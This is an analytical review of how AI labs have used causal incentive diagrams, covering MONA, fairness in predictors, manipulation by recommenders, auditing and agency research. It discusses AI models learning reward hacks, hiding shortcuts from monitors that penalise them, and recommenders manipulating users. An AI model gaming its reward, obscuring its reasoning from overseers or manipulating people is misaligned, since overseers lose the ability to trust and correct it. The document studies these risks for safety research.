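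Two ideas in the 2024 summary, the algorithm for discovering agents and the long-run consistency checks, are missing from the later one. That doesn't mean they failed, since the team has been open about research that disappointed it. In 2024 it reported that Tracr, a tool for building test networks, had been used less than it had hoped, and that it would stop investing in the "science of deep learning". By 2026 it had moved most of its interpretability research away from sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into simpler features, because the results on practical tasks were mostly negative. Neither summary contains a similar verdict on incentive analysis. The researchers most likely moved on to questions about agency without first testing the diagrams in production, although they could have run such a test and not published it.

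Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro addressed a closely related question with tests of instrumental reasoning, which is roughly the ability to work out that influencing one thing would help to achieve another. The tests came from the team's research on stealth and situational awareness. They measure whether a model can reason its way to a harmful plan, whereas an incentive diagram shows whether the model's training would reward such a plan.

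### What MONA owes to the diagrams

MONA is the clearest example of causal incentive analysis influencing a lab's proposal for training models. Shah and Farquhar discuss it under amplified oversight, as an alternative to strengthening the overseer. They explain MONA in terms of the incentive it removes but don't mention causal diagrams.

The diagrams do appear in the original paper. In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues use the 2021 criterion to prove which incentives MONA removes. The proof relies on a chain from an action, through successive states, to a later reward.

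This proof does not require finding out how a particular environment works, which is the hardest part of incentive analysis. The chain is the same whether the agent is writing code or assessing loans, because each state leads to the next. A path-specific objective for a recommender, by contrast, requires someone to know how posts change opinions.

It is harder to say how much the diagrams contributed to the design. Anyone who knows that MONA gives an action no credit for later rewards could reach the same conclusion without the criterion, and Christiano had proposed a similar agent in 2014. But Sebastian Farquhar, MONA's lead author, had earlier worked with Carey and Everitt on path-specific objectives and may have brought that way of thinking to the project. Notes from the early design discussions would show whether someone drew the diagram before settling on the training rule or added it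 afterwards to prove a property the team already expected.

Neither team summary mentions Google using MONA to train a Gemini model for release. The documented uptake at Google DeepMind is therefore a research programme, one training proposal with a proof based on the criterion, and a general statement that the work informs other safety measures.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

There is less evidence about other labs. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers work published from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025 and lists some of each lab's publications. None of the titles it gives for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta refers to causal influence diagrams or to the incentive concepts defined with them. The review mentions the Causal Incentives Working Group only as one of Google DeepMind's safety teams.

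Titles are a poor guide, though. Searching them would also miss MONA, whose full title mentions neither causality nor incentives. Labs also keep much of their safety work private. Shah and Farquhar say that most of their team's work developing safeguards is unpublished, as is its recent experimental work on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge. Researchers at any lab could sketch a causal diagram, change a reward because of it and leave no public record.

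People at these companies may therefore use the method even though there are no published examples. But if incentive diagrams were a standard part of how labs argue that their models are safe, some examples would probably be public, because a company relying on a proof that its training gives a model no incentive to deceive people would have good reason to publish it. The best places to look are safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a company will take as its models become more dangerous, and system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Arb Research, OpenAI's system cards contain much of its public safety work.

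Labs can also reason about incentives without the formal method. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, one of the OpenAI papers in the review, covers a problem close to the earlier example of a penalty that teaches a model to hide its shortcuts. A CID can represent this problem, but a researcher can also see it by asking what the penalty rewards. The diagrams would be worth adopting only if they revealed problems that such informal reasoning misses, or ruled problems out more reliably.

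### The view from the rest of the field

Arb Research's review is the third in a yearly series that tries to list everyone working on technical AI safety. Causal incentives had an entry in the first two, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, but not in the third.

| Year | Place in the review | Estimated full-time staff | Funding | Critiques |
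|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Own entry, under "Understanding agency" | 4–8 | Funder unknown; "small fraction of Deepmind" | Left blank |
| 2024 | Own entry, under "Understanding agency" | 1–10 | EA Funds, Manifund, DeepMind | "Not found" |
| 2025 | No entry; named as a Google DeepMind team | None given | None given | None given |

The 2023 reviewers estimated that about 80 people were working on mechanistic interpretability and about 40 on safety at DeepMind as a whole. The causal programme had only four to eight. These estimates are rough, but a group that small would probably have produced few practical applications even if its method were very useful.

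The first two entries also describe different aims. In 2023 the aim was to use causal models to design environments that give an agent no incentive to "defect", mainly through path-specific objectives, and the main obstacle was the stability of delicate variables. In 2024 the aim was to understand agents. According to the 2024 review, the group had originally wanted to design environments without bad incentives, "hence the name". The review's two example papers were about causal world models and goal-directedness. The same change of direction appears in Google DeepMind's summaries, and the 2024 review shows that it had begun well before 2026.

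In 2025 the reviewers listed the group's research under several other topics. They classed a paper by Carey and others on responsiveness, control and impact incentives as AI control research, which aims to get useful work safely from models that might be trying to cause harm. They put the goal-directedness tests under capability evaluations and a paper on multi-agent influence diagrams under theory for aligning several AIs. MONA appeared in more than one place. The review's "Causal Abstractions" entry covers a separate line of research, which tests whether a neural network implements a simpler causal model.

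The missing entry is weak evidence of decline. Arb Research had reorganised the review that year to focus more on types of solution and less on prominent individuals, which would tend to split up a programme built around a small group. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they warn readers not to infer much about a paper's or researcher's relevance from an omission. They also listed organisations with no public output that year and agendas known to be inactive, and causal incentives appeared on neither list.

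The empty "critiques" column is also misleading, because Christiano's comments and Armstrong and Gorman's objection had both been public since 2021. The reviewers may have missed them, although if more labs had been using the method, it would probably have attracted criticism that was harder to miss.

#### The people and the software

A tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, listed 13 members of the working group and where they worked. Eleven were at universities, including five at Oxford and two at Imperial College London. The other two, Tom Everitt and Jonathan Richens, were at Google DeepMind, and Arb Research still named them among the company's safety researchers in late 2025. They are the group's most direct connection to a frontier lab, and both have worked on the newer research into agency.

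The group's publications show a similar balance between theory and application. In April 2025 the Causal Incentives Working Group's website listed 20 papers, including two marked as superseded. Six were from 2023 and two from 2024, though the list omitted *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The site's short descriptions of the papers mention theorems, algorithms and experiments, but no deployed product.

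Hahm and colleagues based their diagram-building functions on PyCID, the group's software. This is evidence of academic use outside the group, but not of adoption by labs. Download counts would not show lab adoption either, because they include students following tutorials as well as engineers checking reward functions.

### Why uptake has been limited

Carey told Christiano in 2021 that the group's projects had to fit into people's doctorates. The 2023 membership list makes this a plausible explanation for the group as a whole. Doctoral students can prove theorems about small diagrams and publish them at conferences without access to a company's training system. But this doesn't explain why causal research at Google DeepMind also moved towards agency, since employees there had no theses to write and were much closer to the company's models.

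Changes in how developers train AI may have mattered more. The early papers on reward tampering and overrides were about agents that learn from reward. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it to imitate examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before they use reinforcement learning. Shah and Farquhar cite a study titled *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. If a model's safety depends mainly on the examples it imitates, a diagram of its rewards will miss the most important influence on its behaviour.

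This explanation is less convincing for the newest systems, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train agents on long tasks, where multi-step reward hacks can arise. If the move to language models had been the main obstacle, interest in incentive diagrams should be recovering. MONA could be an early sign of that, but the causal alignment paragraph from July 2026 does not suggest a wider recovery.

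The effort of modelling, which Carey emphasised in the thesis, fits the evidence better. Path-specific objectives need data about users that is hard to obtain. MONA does not, and it is the design that Google DeepMind has pursued most recently, though providing good approval for every step also takes effort. The effort of modelling can't be the whole explanation, however. It explains why companies haven't adopted path-specific objectives, but it is a weaker explanation for why so few published training plans include a diagram, because a rough diagram with no numbers takes little work and can still rule out an incentive.

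Short timelines are the reason with the most direct support from a lab, although Shah and Farquhar were explaining the priorities of Deep Alignment, a newer part of their team, rather than what happened to causal research. They write that the team used to favour conceptual approaches that might work even for superintelligent systems, and avoided Gemini's immediate priorities. They changed course partly because they think current models may resemble the ones that will greatly speed up AI research. They also want to be prepared if near-future Gemini models start to drive that research themselves. On this view, methods that help current models take priority over theories that might help later ones.

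Causal incentives were already not among the team's big bets in 2024, before the change that Shah and Farquhar describe. Short timelines may have kept incentive analysis from becoming a priority after that, but they don't explain why it wasn't one before. The team also continued some theoretical work, publishing proofs about debate and including theorems in its newer causal work.

A simpler explanation, favoured by sceptics, is that developers learn too little from the diagrams. If nearly every useful system has a path to some worrying incentive, as Christiano argued, drawing a diagram will give a busy team little new information. This could account for limited uptake before and after 2024. However, no lab has published a trial in which developers used the diagrams and found them unhelpful, so low uptake is not yet evidence that the method fails.

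Some of these explanations could be tested against what labs do. If uptake has been limited because the research was doctoral work, former students who join labs should begin to apply the method there. If the reason is that modelling takes too much effort, designs that work for any task, like MONA, should spread, while those that need data about users should not. If the reason is short AI timelines, other conceptual research at the same lab should have shrunk by about as much.

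Testing the sceptics' explanation would require records from inside a lab. For example, a company could ask half of the teams building new reinforcement learning environments to draw a diagram before training, and the rest to spend the same time reviewing their rewards in the usual way. It could then record how long each review took, whether it led to a change, and how many reward hacks appeared in training. If the diagrams took little time and led to useful changes, the low uptake so far would reflect how few people know the method. If they led to no useful changes, that would be direct evidence for the sceptics' explanation, which currently has none.

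## Where the analysis adds the most value

AI labs have made little use of causal incentive analysis, but it may be more valuable for some purposes than others. Researchers have proposed it for checking training schemes, making predictions fair, measuring manipulation and auditing AI systems, and some now treat it as the basis for a general theory of agents. In each case, a causal diagram is worth drawing only if it reveals something that a careful person wouldn't find just by asking what the reward favours.

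In 2024 Carey judged the programme against the goals of the thesis and counted the first, making safety problems more precise and better organised, as a success. For example, the work on path-specific objectives showed that worries about users' preferences and those about training data have the same form, an incentive to control something delicate, and that several separate remedies also share a form.

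Carey claimed only partial success for practical design. Researchers had tried path-specific objectives on a toy recommender and a test for intention on language models, and others had proposed methods for measuring manipulation and for auditing. But few projects had tried to turn the concepts into practical specifications, and Carey did not yet know how well they would work. The thesis contains worked examples but no experiments on AI systems. One of its three main chapters is about finding a complete criterion for value of information when an agent makes several decisions, which Carey calls "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to AI safety. Carey advises starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts only where they help.

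### Screening training schemes

MONA is a good test of what diagrams add to the design of a training scheme, because its developers published both an informal and a formal argument. Farquhar and colleagues first argue informally that an agent indifferent to later rewards has no reason to set up a hack. They then use causal influence diagrams to "formalize this observation".

The blog post by Farquhar and colleagues makes the whole case without a causal diagram. It even mentions that the agent can still gain by making a bad step look good, the main remaining danger identified by the theorem.

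In the paper's acknowledgements, Farquhar and colleagues thank Tom Everitt for conversations about applying the diagrams "to our work", which suggests that the work predated them. The diagrams may still have influenced it indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues credit earlier diagram-based research with leading to "decoupled approval", a related method from 2020. They also describe the recommender in *Agent Incentives* as a special case of MONA with the environment's reward removed.

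Informal reasoning also revealed a problem that the basic diagram misses. Suppose the overseer in the loan task bases approval on a prediction market, where traders bet on how well each summary will turn out. The traders might notice that a summary secretly encodes the applicant's nationality and predict a high reward, without mentioning that this is cheating. The overseer would then approve the summary and reinforce the hack. The diagram has no path from the agent's action through later states to its approval, because the overseer gives approval before the real outcome occurs. But approval still depends on the predicted consequences, as in Christiano's example of the predictor and the chooser. Adding mechanisms to the diagram could expose this link, but only if the analyst thought about how the traders learn what to predict.

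Diagrams are more likely to help with complicated schemes. In one variant of MONA, the agent optimises its rewards over the next few steps instead of just one. Rewards beyond that horizon still affect how the agent learns to act at later steps, and those actions affect what it earns within the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues call the result a "complicated coupling" whose effects are hard to predict. They also thank their colleague Neel Nanda for finding a subtle problem in their earlier descriptions of this variant. A diagram that showed how each step's policy depends on later rewards would make such a connection harder to overlook.

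Developers face a similar question about a model's written reasoning, which some kinds of training can make less informative. Shah and Farquhar report that Google DeepMind has developed a framework for analysing when developers can safely optimise this reasoning. It's unclear whether the framework uses diagrams, because their one-sentence description doesn't mention any and they list it with their work on monitoring, separately from their causal research.

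A diagram could help here if the analyst chose the nodes well. When developers reward only the final answer, the written reasoning still lies on the path to reward, because it affects the answer. The criterion therefore permits an incentive to control the reasoning whether or not a monitor also penalises it. The criterion distinguishes the two schemes only if the monitor's verdict has its own node. It then permits an incentive to control the verdict when the verdict counts towards the reward, and rules one out when the verdict affects nothing the model is training on. But an analyst who knew to add that node would probably have recognised the danger already.

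Developers who find a possible incentive also need to know how much it matters. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) proposes using causal methods to estimate the effects of design choices from existing logs. For example, a company might send its hardest questions to its largest model, which would make that model look worse in a simple comparison. Causal methods can sometimes correct for this. Developers already ask about the effects of design choices every day, so this kind of causal research has an advantage over incentive diagrams in competing for their time.

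Researchers could test whether diagrams help with screening by collecting variants of a scheme like MONA, such as versions with different horizons or sources of approval. Before anyone trained a model, reviewers would predict which variants allow multi-step hacks, first by informal reasoning and then with a diagram. A control group would get the same extra time without a diagram. The simplest version of MONA would be a poor test because the informal argument already gives the right answer.

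### Fair predictions

Causal incentive analysis suits predictors better than general-purpose agents. A model that scores job applicants, for example, may have only a few inputs, all of which its developers can name, and in the simplest cases its predictions don't change the outcomes it predicts. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) uses incentive analysis to show how a model can favour one group even when the outcomes in its training data favour neither.

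In one example, equal numbers of men and women take a music course, and half of each group has high aptitude. 95% of the high-aptitude students and 5% of the others pass the final test, so men and women pass at the same rate. A model has to predict the final result from an initial test that is biased against women. All high-aptitude men pass it, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Among the other students, 5% of both men and women pass it.

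The table shows the best estimate of each student's chance of passing the final test, calculated from these rates.

| | Gender hidden from the model | Men, gender visible | Women, gender visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the initial test | 90.5% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| Failed the initial test | 9.5% | 5.0% | 13.6% |

Without gender as an input, the model's predictions average 52% for men and 48% for women, because fewer women pass the initial test. With gender as an input, the model learns that failing the initial test is weaker evidence of low aptitude for a woman than for a man, and its predictions average 50% for both groups. Leaving gender out therefore creates a gap that doesn't exist in the final results.

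Ashurst and colleagues measure the unfairness a model introduces by subtracting the gap between groups in the real outcomes from the gap in the predictions. They prove that a model has no incentive to introduce such a gap if it can see the sensitive attribute and its training makes the average outcome the best prediction. Training that minimises the squared error has this property. Let Y be the outcome, A the person's group and X the model's other inputs. The best prediction is E[Y | X, A], and averaging it over everyone in a group gives:

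E[ E[Y | X, A] | A ] = E[Y | A]

Each group's average prediction therefore equals its average outcome. This step doesn't need a diagram, and earlier researchers had noticed the effect in models where all relationships are linear.

The diagram is more useful when developers can't give the model the sensitive attribute, perhaps for legal reasons. It shows when leaving the attribute out is harmless by this measure, which is when the attribute would have no value of information given the other inputs. In another example, gender affects whether applicants studied maths or statistics, and their degree affects how they do on a hiring test. Gender has no other effect on the result, so adding it wouldn't improve the predictions of a model that already uses the degree. If that model minimises squared error, it introduces no gap.

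The way developers score mistakes still matters. Suppose that 80% of the men and 20% of the women studied maths, the rest studied statistics, and 51% of maths graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass the hiring test. Men then pass 1.2 percentage points more often than women. If the model must answer yes or no and is scored only on accuracy, it does best by predicting that every maths graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail. It then predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 60 percentage points.

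This is the best evidence that incentive analysis can improve on intuition. Many people would expect a model to be fairer if it can't see gender, and the analysis shows why hiding gender can fail and when it is safe. A developer would also think of the variables anyway, so the analysis depends less on the analyst's imagination than it does for an agent that might find an unexpected way to earn reward.

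The remedy has limits, because the result concerns group averages and doesn't guarantee fair treatment for any individual. If the music school accepted everyone with a prediction above 50%, it would accept exactly the students who passed the initial test. That would be 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women, even with gender as an input to the model. Women who passed the test also get slightly lower predictions when gender is an input, which they might reasonably consider unfair.

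The criteria also flag many harmless cases. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met the criterion for yes-or-no scoring, and 1,000 that met the stricter criterion for scoring that favours the average outcome. Only 20% of the first group and 16% of the second introduced a gap of more than 0.01. This is some evidence on how often a possible incentive is real, though the models were random and the incentive studied was not the incentive to control a variable.

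Developers with suitable data can often measure the gap directly, so the diagram adds value for them only if it helps them choose a remedy. A fair comparison would give two groups of developers the same biased predictor and measurements, give only one group the diagram, and test which group reduces the gap with less loss of accuracy.

### Measuring manipulation

Recommenders also have variables that people can name, such as clicks and opinions, but they influence the people whose behaviour they predict. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four elements that a definition of manipulation might use:

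- an incentive to change a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences
- an intent to do so
- covertness, meaning that the person is unaware of the attempt
- harm

They suggest using instrumental control incentives to make the first element precise. They expect incentives in training to cause a significant share of the manipulation that AI systems learn, so finding those incentives could help developers prevent it.

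A diagram can be most helpful when the incentive comes from outside the system's own objective. Suppose a company trains recommenders to predict the next click and keeps the versions that earn the most over several months. No single version plans months ahead, but the company may still be selecting for recommenders that gradually make people easier to keep on the site. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining and tuning can have this effect. An analyst who examined only the next-click objective would miss it, while a diagram that treated the company's choice of version as the decision would include the path from a recommender's effect on users to later earnings.

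Carroll and colleagues also explain why an incentive alone is a poor definition of manipulation. A randomly initialised system could manipulate someone by chance without any incentive, and a language model could imitate manipulative passages in its training text. Conversely, a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn has an incentive to change their beliefs and would be useless without one, so a rule against all such incentives would prohibit it.

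Choosing the nodes is also difficult. Researchers may disagree about how to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences, and an AI system may not represent people in either of these terms. Even with the right nodes, a diagram can't determine whether a change is harmful. For example, if users would have become more polarised without the recommender, somebody must still decide whether that is an acceptable baseline.

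In 2023 Carroll and colleagues found no work that applied causal influence diagrams to language models. MONA and the methods for building diagrams with language models have since done so, but neither provides a measure of manipulation. To test whether information about incentives would improve such a measure, researchers could train simulated recommenders and predict which ones will become manipulative with more training, first from their current behaviour alone and then with information about their incentives added. If the predictions didn't improve, direct measurements of behaviour would be enough.

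### Auditing and regulation

A method that needs no numbers could be more useful to auditors than to developers, because auditors often have less information. Carey cites a 2024 proposal by Sharkey and colleagues to use incentive concepts in safety audits. Ashurst and colleagues point out that graphical criteria can apply to systems that are not yet built, or to proprietary ones whose outputs an auditor can't obtain. The auditor still needs to know, or reasonably assume, how the variables affect one another.

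This case is stronger for large personalised systems. Carroll and colleagues explain that companies may show people so many different adverts that they can't feasibly monitor them all. If an auditor could establish that the objective gives a system no incentive to exploit a particular weakness, the finding would apply to every advert the system chose, although the auditor would still need to test for side effects.

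Diagrams could also prevent auditors from clearing an unfair system. Ashurst and colleagues imagine a model that scores applicants using only their degrees. Human reviewers consider maths and statistics equally valuable and give each a score of 5, but unfairly add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. If 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women, a model trained on the reviewers' scores will give maths 5.6 and statistics 4.4. An auditor might see only that the model uses degrees, which are relevant to the job, and approve it. A diagram that includes the model's training would show how the reviewers' bias can reach its scores.

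Regulators may need to establish more than an incentive. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends considering incentives, intent and covertness together to identify purposeful manipulation. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in Britain. A path in a causal diagram might help an investigator decide where to look, but it wouldn't prove intent.

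The most serious problem is that auditors may depend on the company for the diagram. A company that leaves out an arrow, by mistake or on purpose, could get a reassuring result for a system with a bad incentive. Requiring access to the training setup would reduce this risk, but an auditor with that much access might learn more by testing the system.

A trial could give auditors systems with known faults and separately vary whether the auditors can test the outputs and whether they draw a diagram. Regulators would have reason to require diagrams if they helped even the auditors who could test the outputs. If diagrams helped only the auditors who couldn't, regulators might do better to demand access for testing.

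### A theory of agency

Several of these uses are limited because a diagram of training doesn't show what the trained system is trying to do. Carroll and colleagues point out that some definitions of intent require access to a system's world model and utility function, which language models usually don't make explicit. A theory for identifying beliefs and goals from behaviour could therefore improve both audits and measures of manipulation. This is the strongest argument for prioritising research on agency.

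The theorems on world models show that some of this information is recoverable in principle. Shah and Farquhar emphasise that the later result doesn't need strong assumptions about rationality. They hope to develop this work into a "general theory of behavioural interpretability". Tools based on such a theory could apply to many systems, whereas an analyst has to draw a new incentive diagram whenever the relevant variables change.

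But the tools don't exist yet, and this research could also produce concepts without a use. To follow Carey's advice, researchers would choose a problem now, such as establishing whether a model intended to mislead someone, and judge the theory by its progress on that problem. The theory also has stronger alternatives than informal reasoning about rewards, because researchers can already examine a model's internal activations or test its behaviour in many situations, and either method might reveal the model's goals sooner.

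On present evidence, diagrams are most useful for simple predictors, where they have produced a clear and surprising result. Agency research could help more with advanced models, but its practical value is much less certain. Researchers could measure that value by training models with different goals that behave alike in one environment, then asking separate teams to predict how the models will behave in another. With equal budgets, one team would use the theory of agency, another interpretability, and a third ordinary behavioural tests. The theory would be the better investment if its team made more accurate predictions, particularly about models that had learned something other than their training reward.
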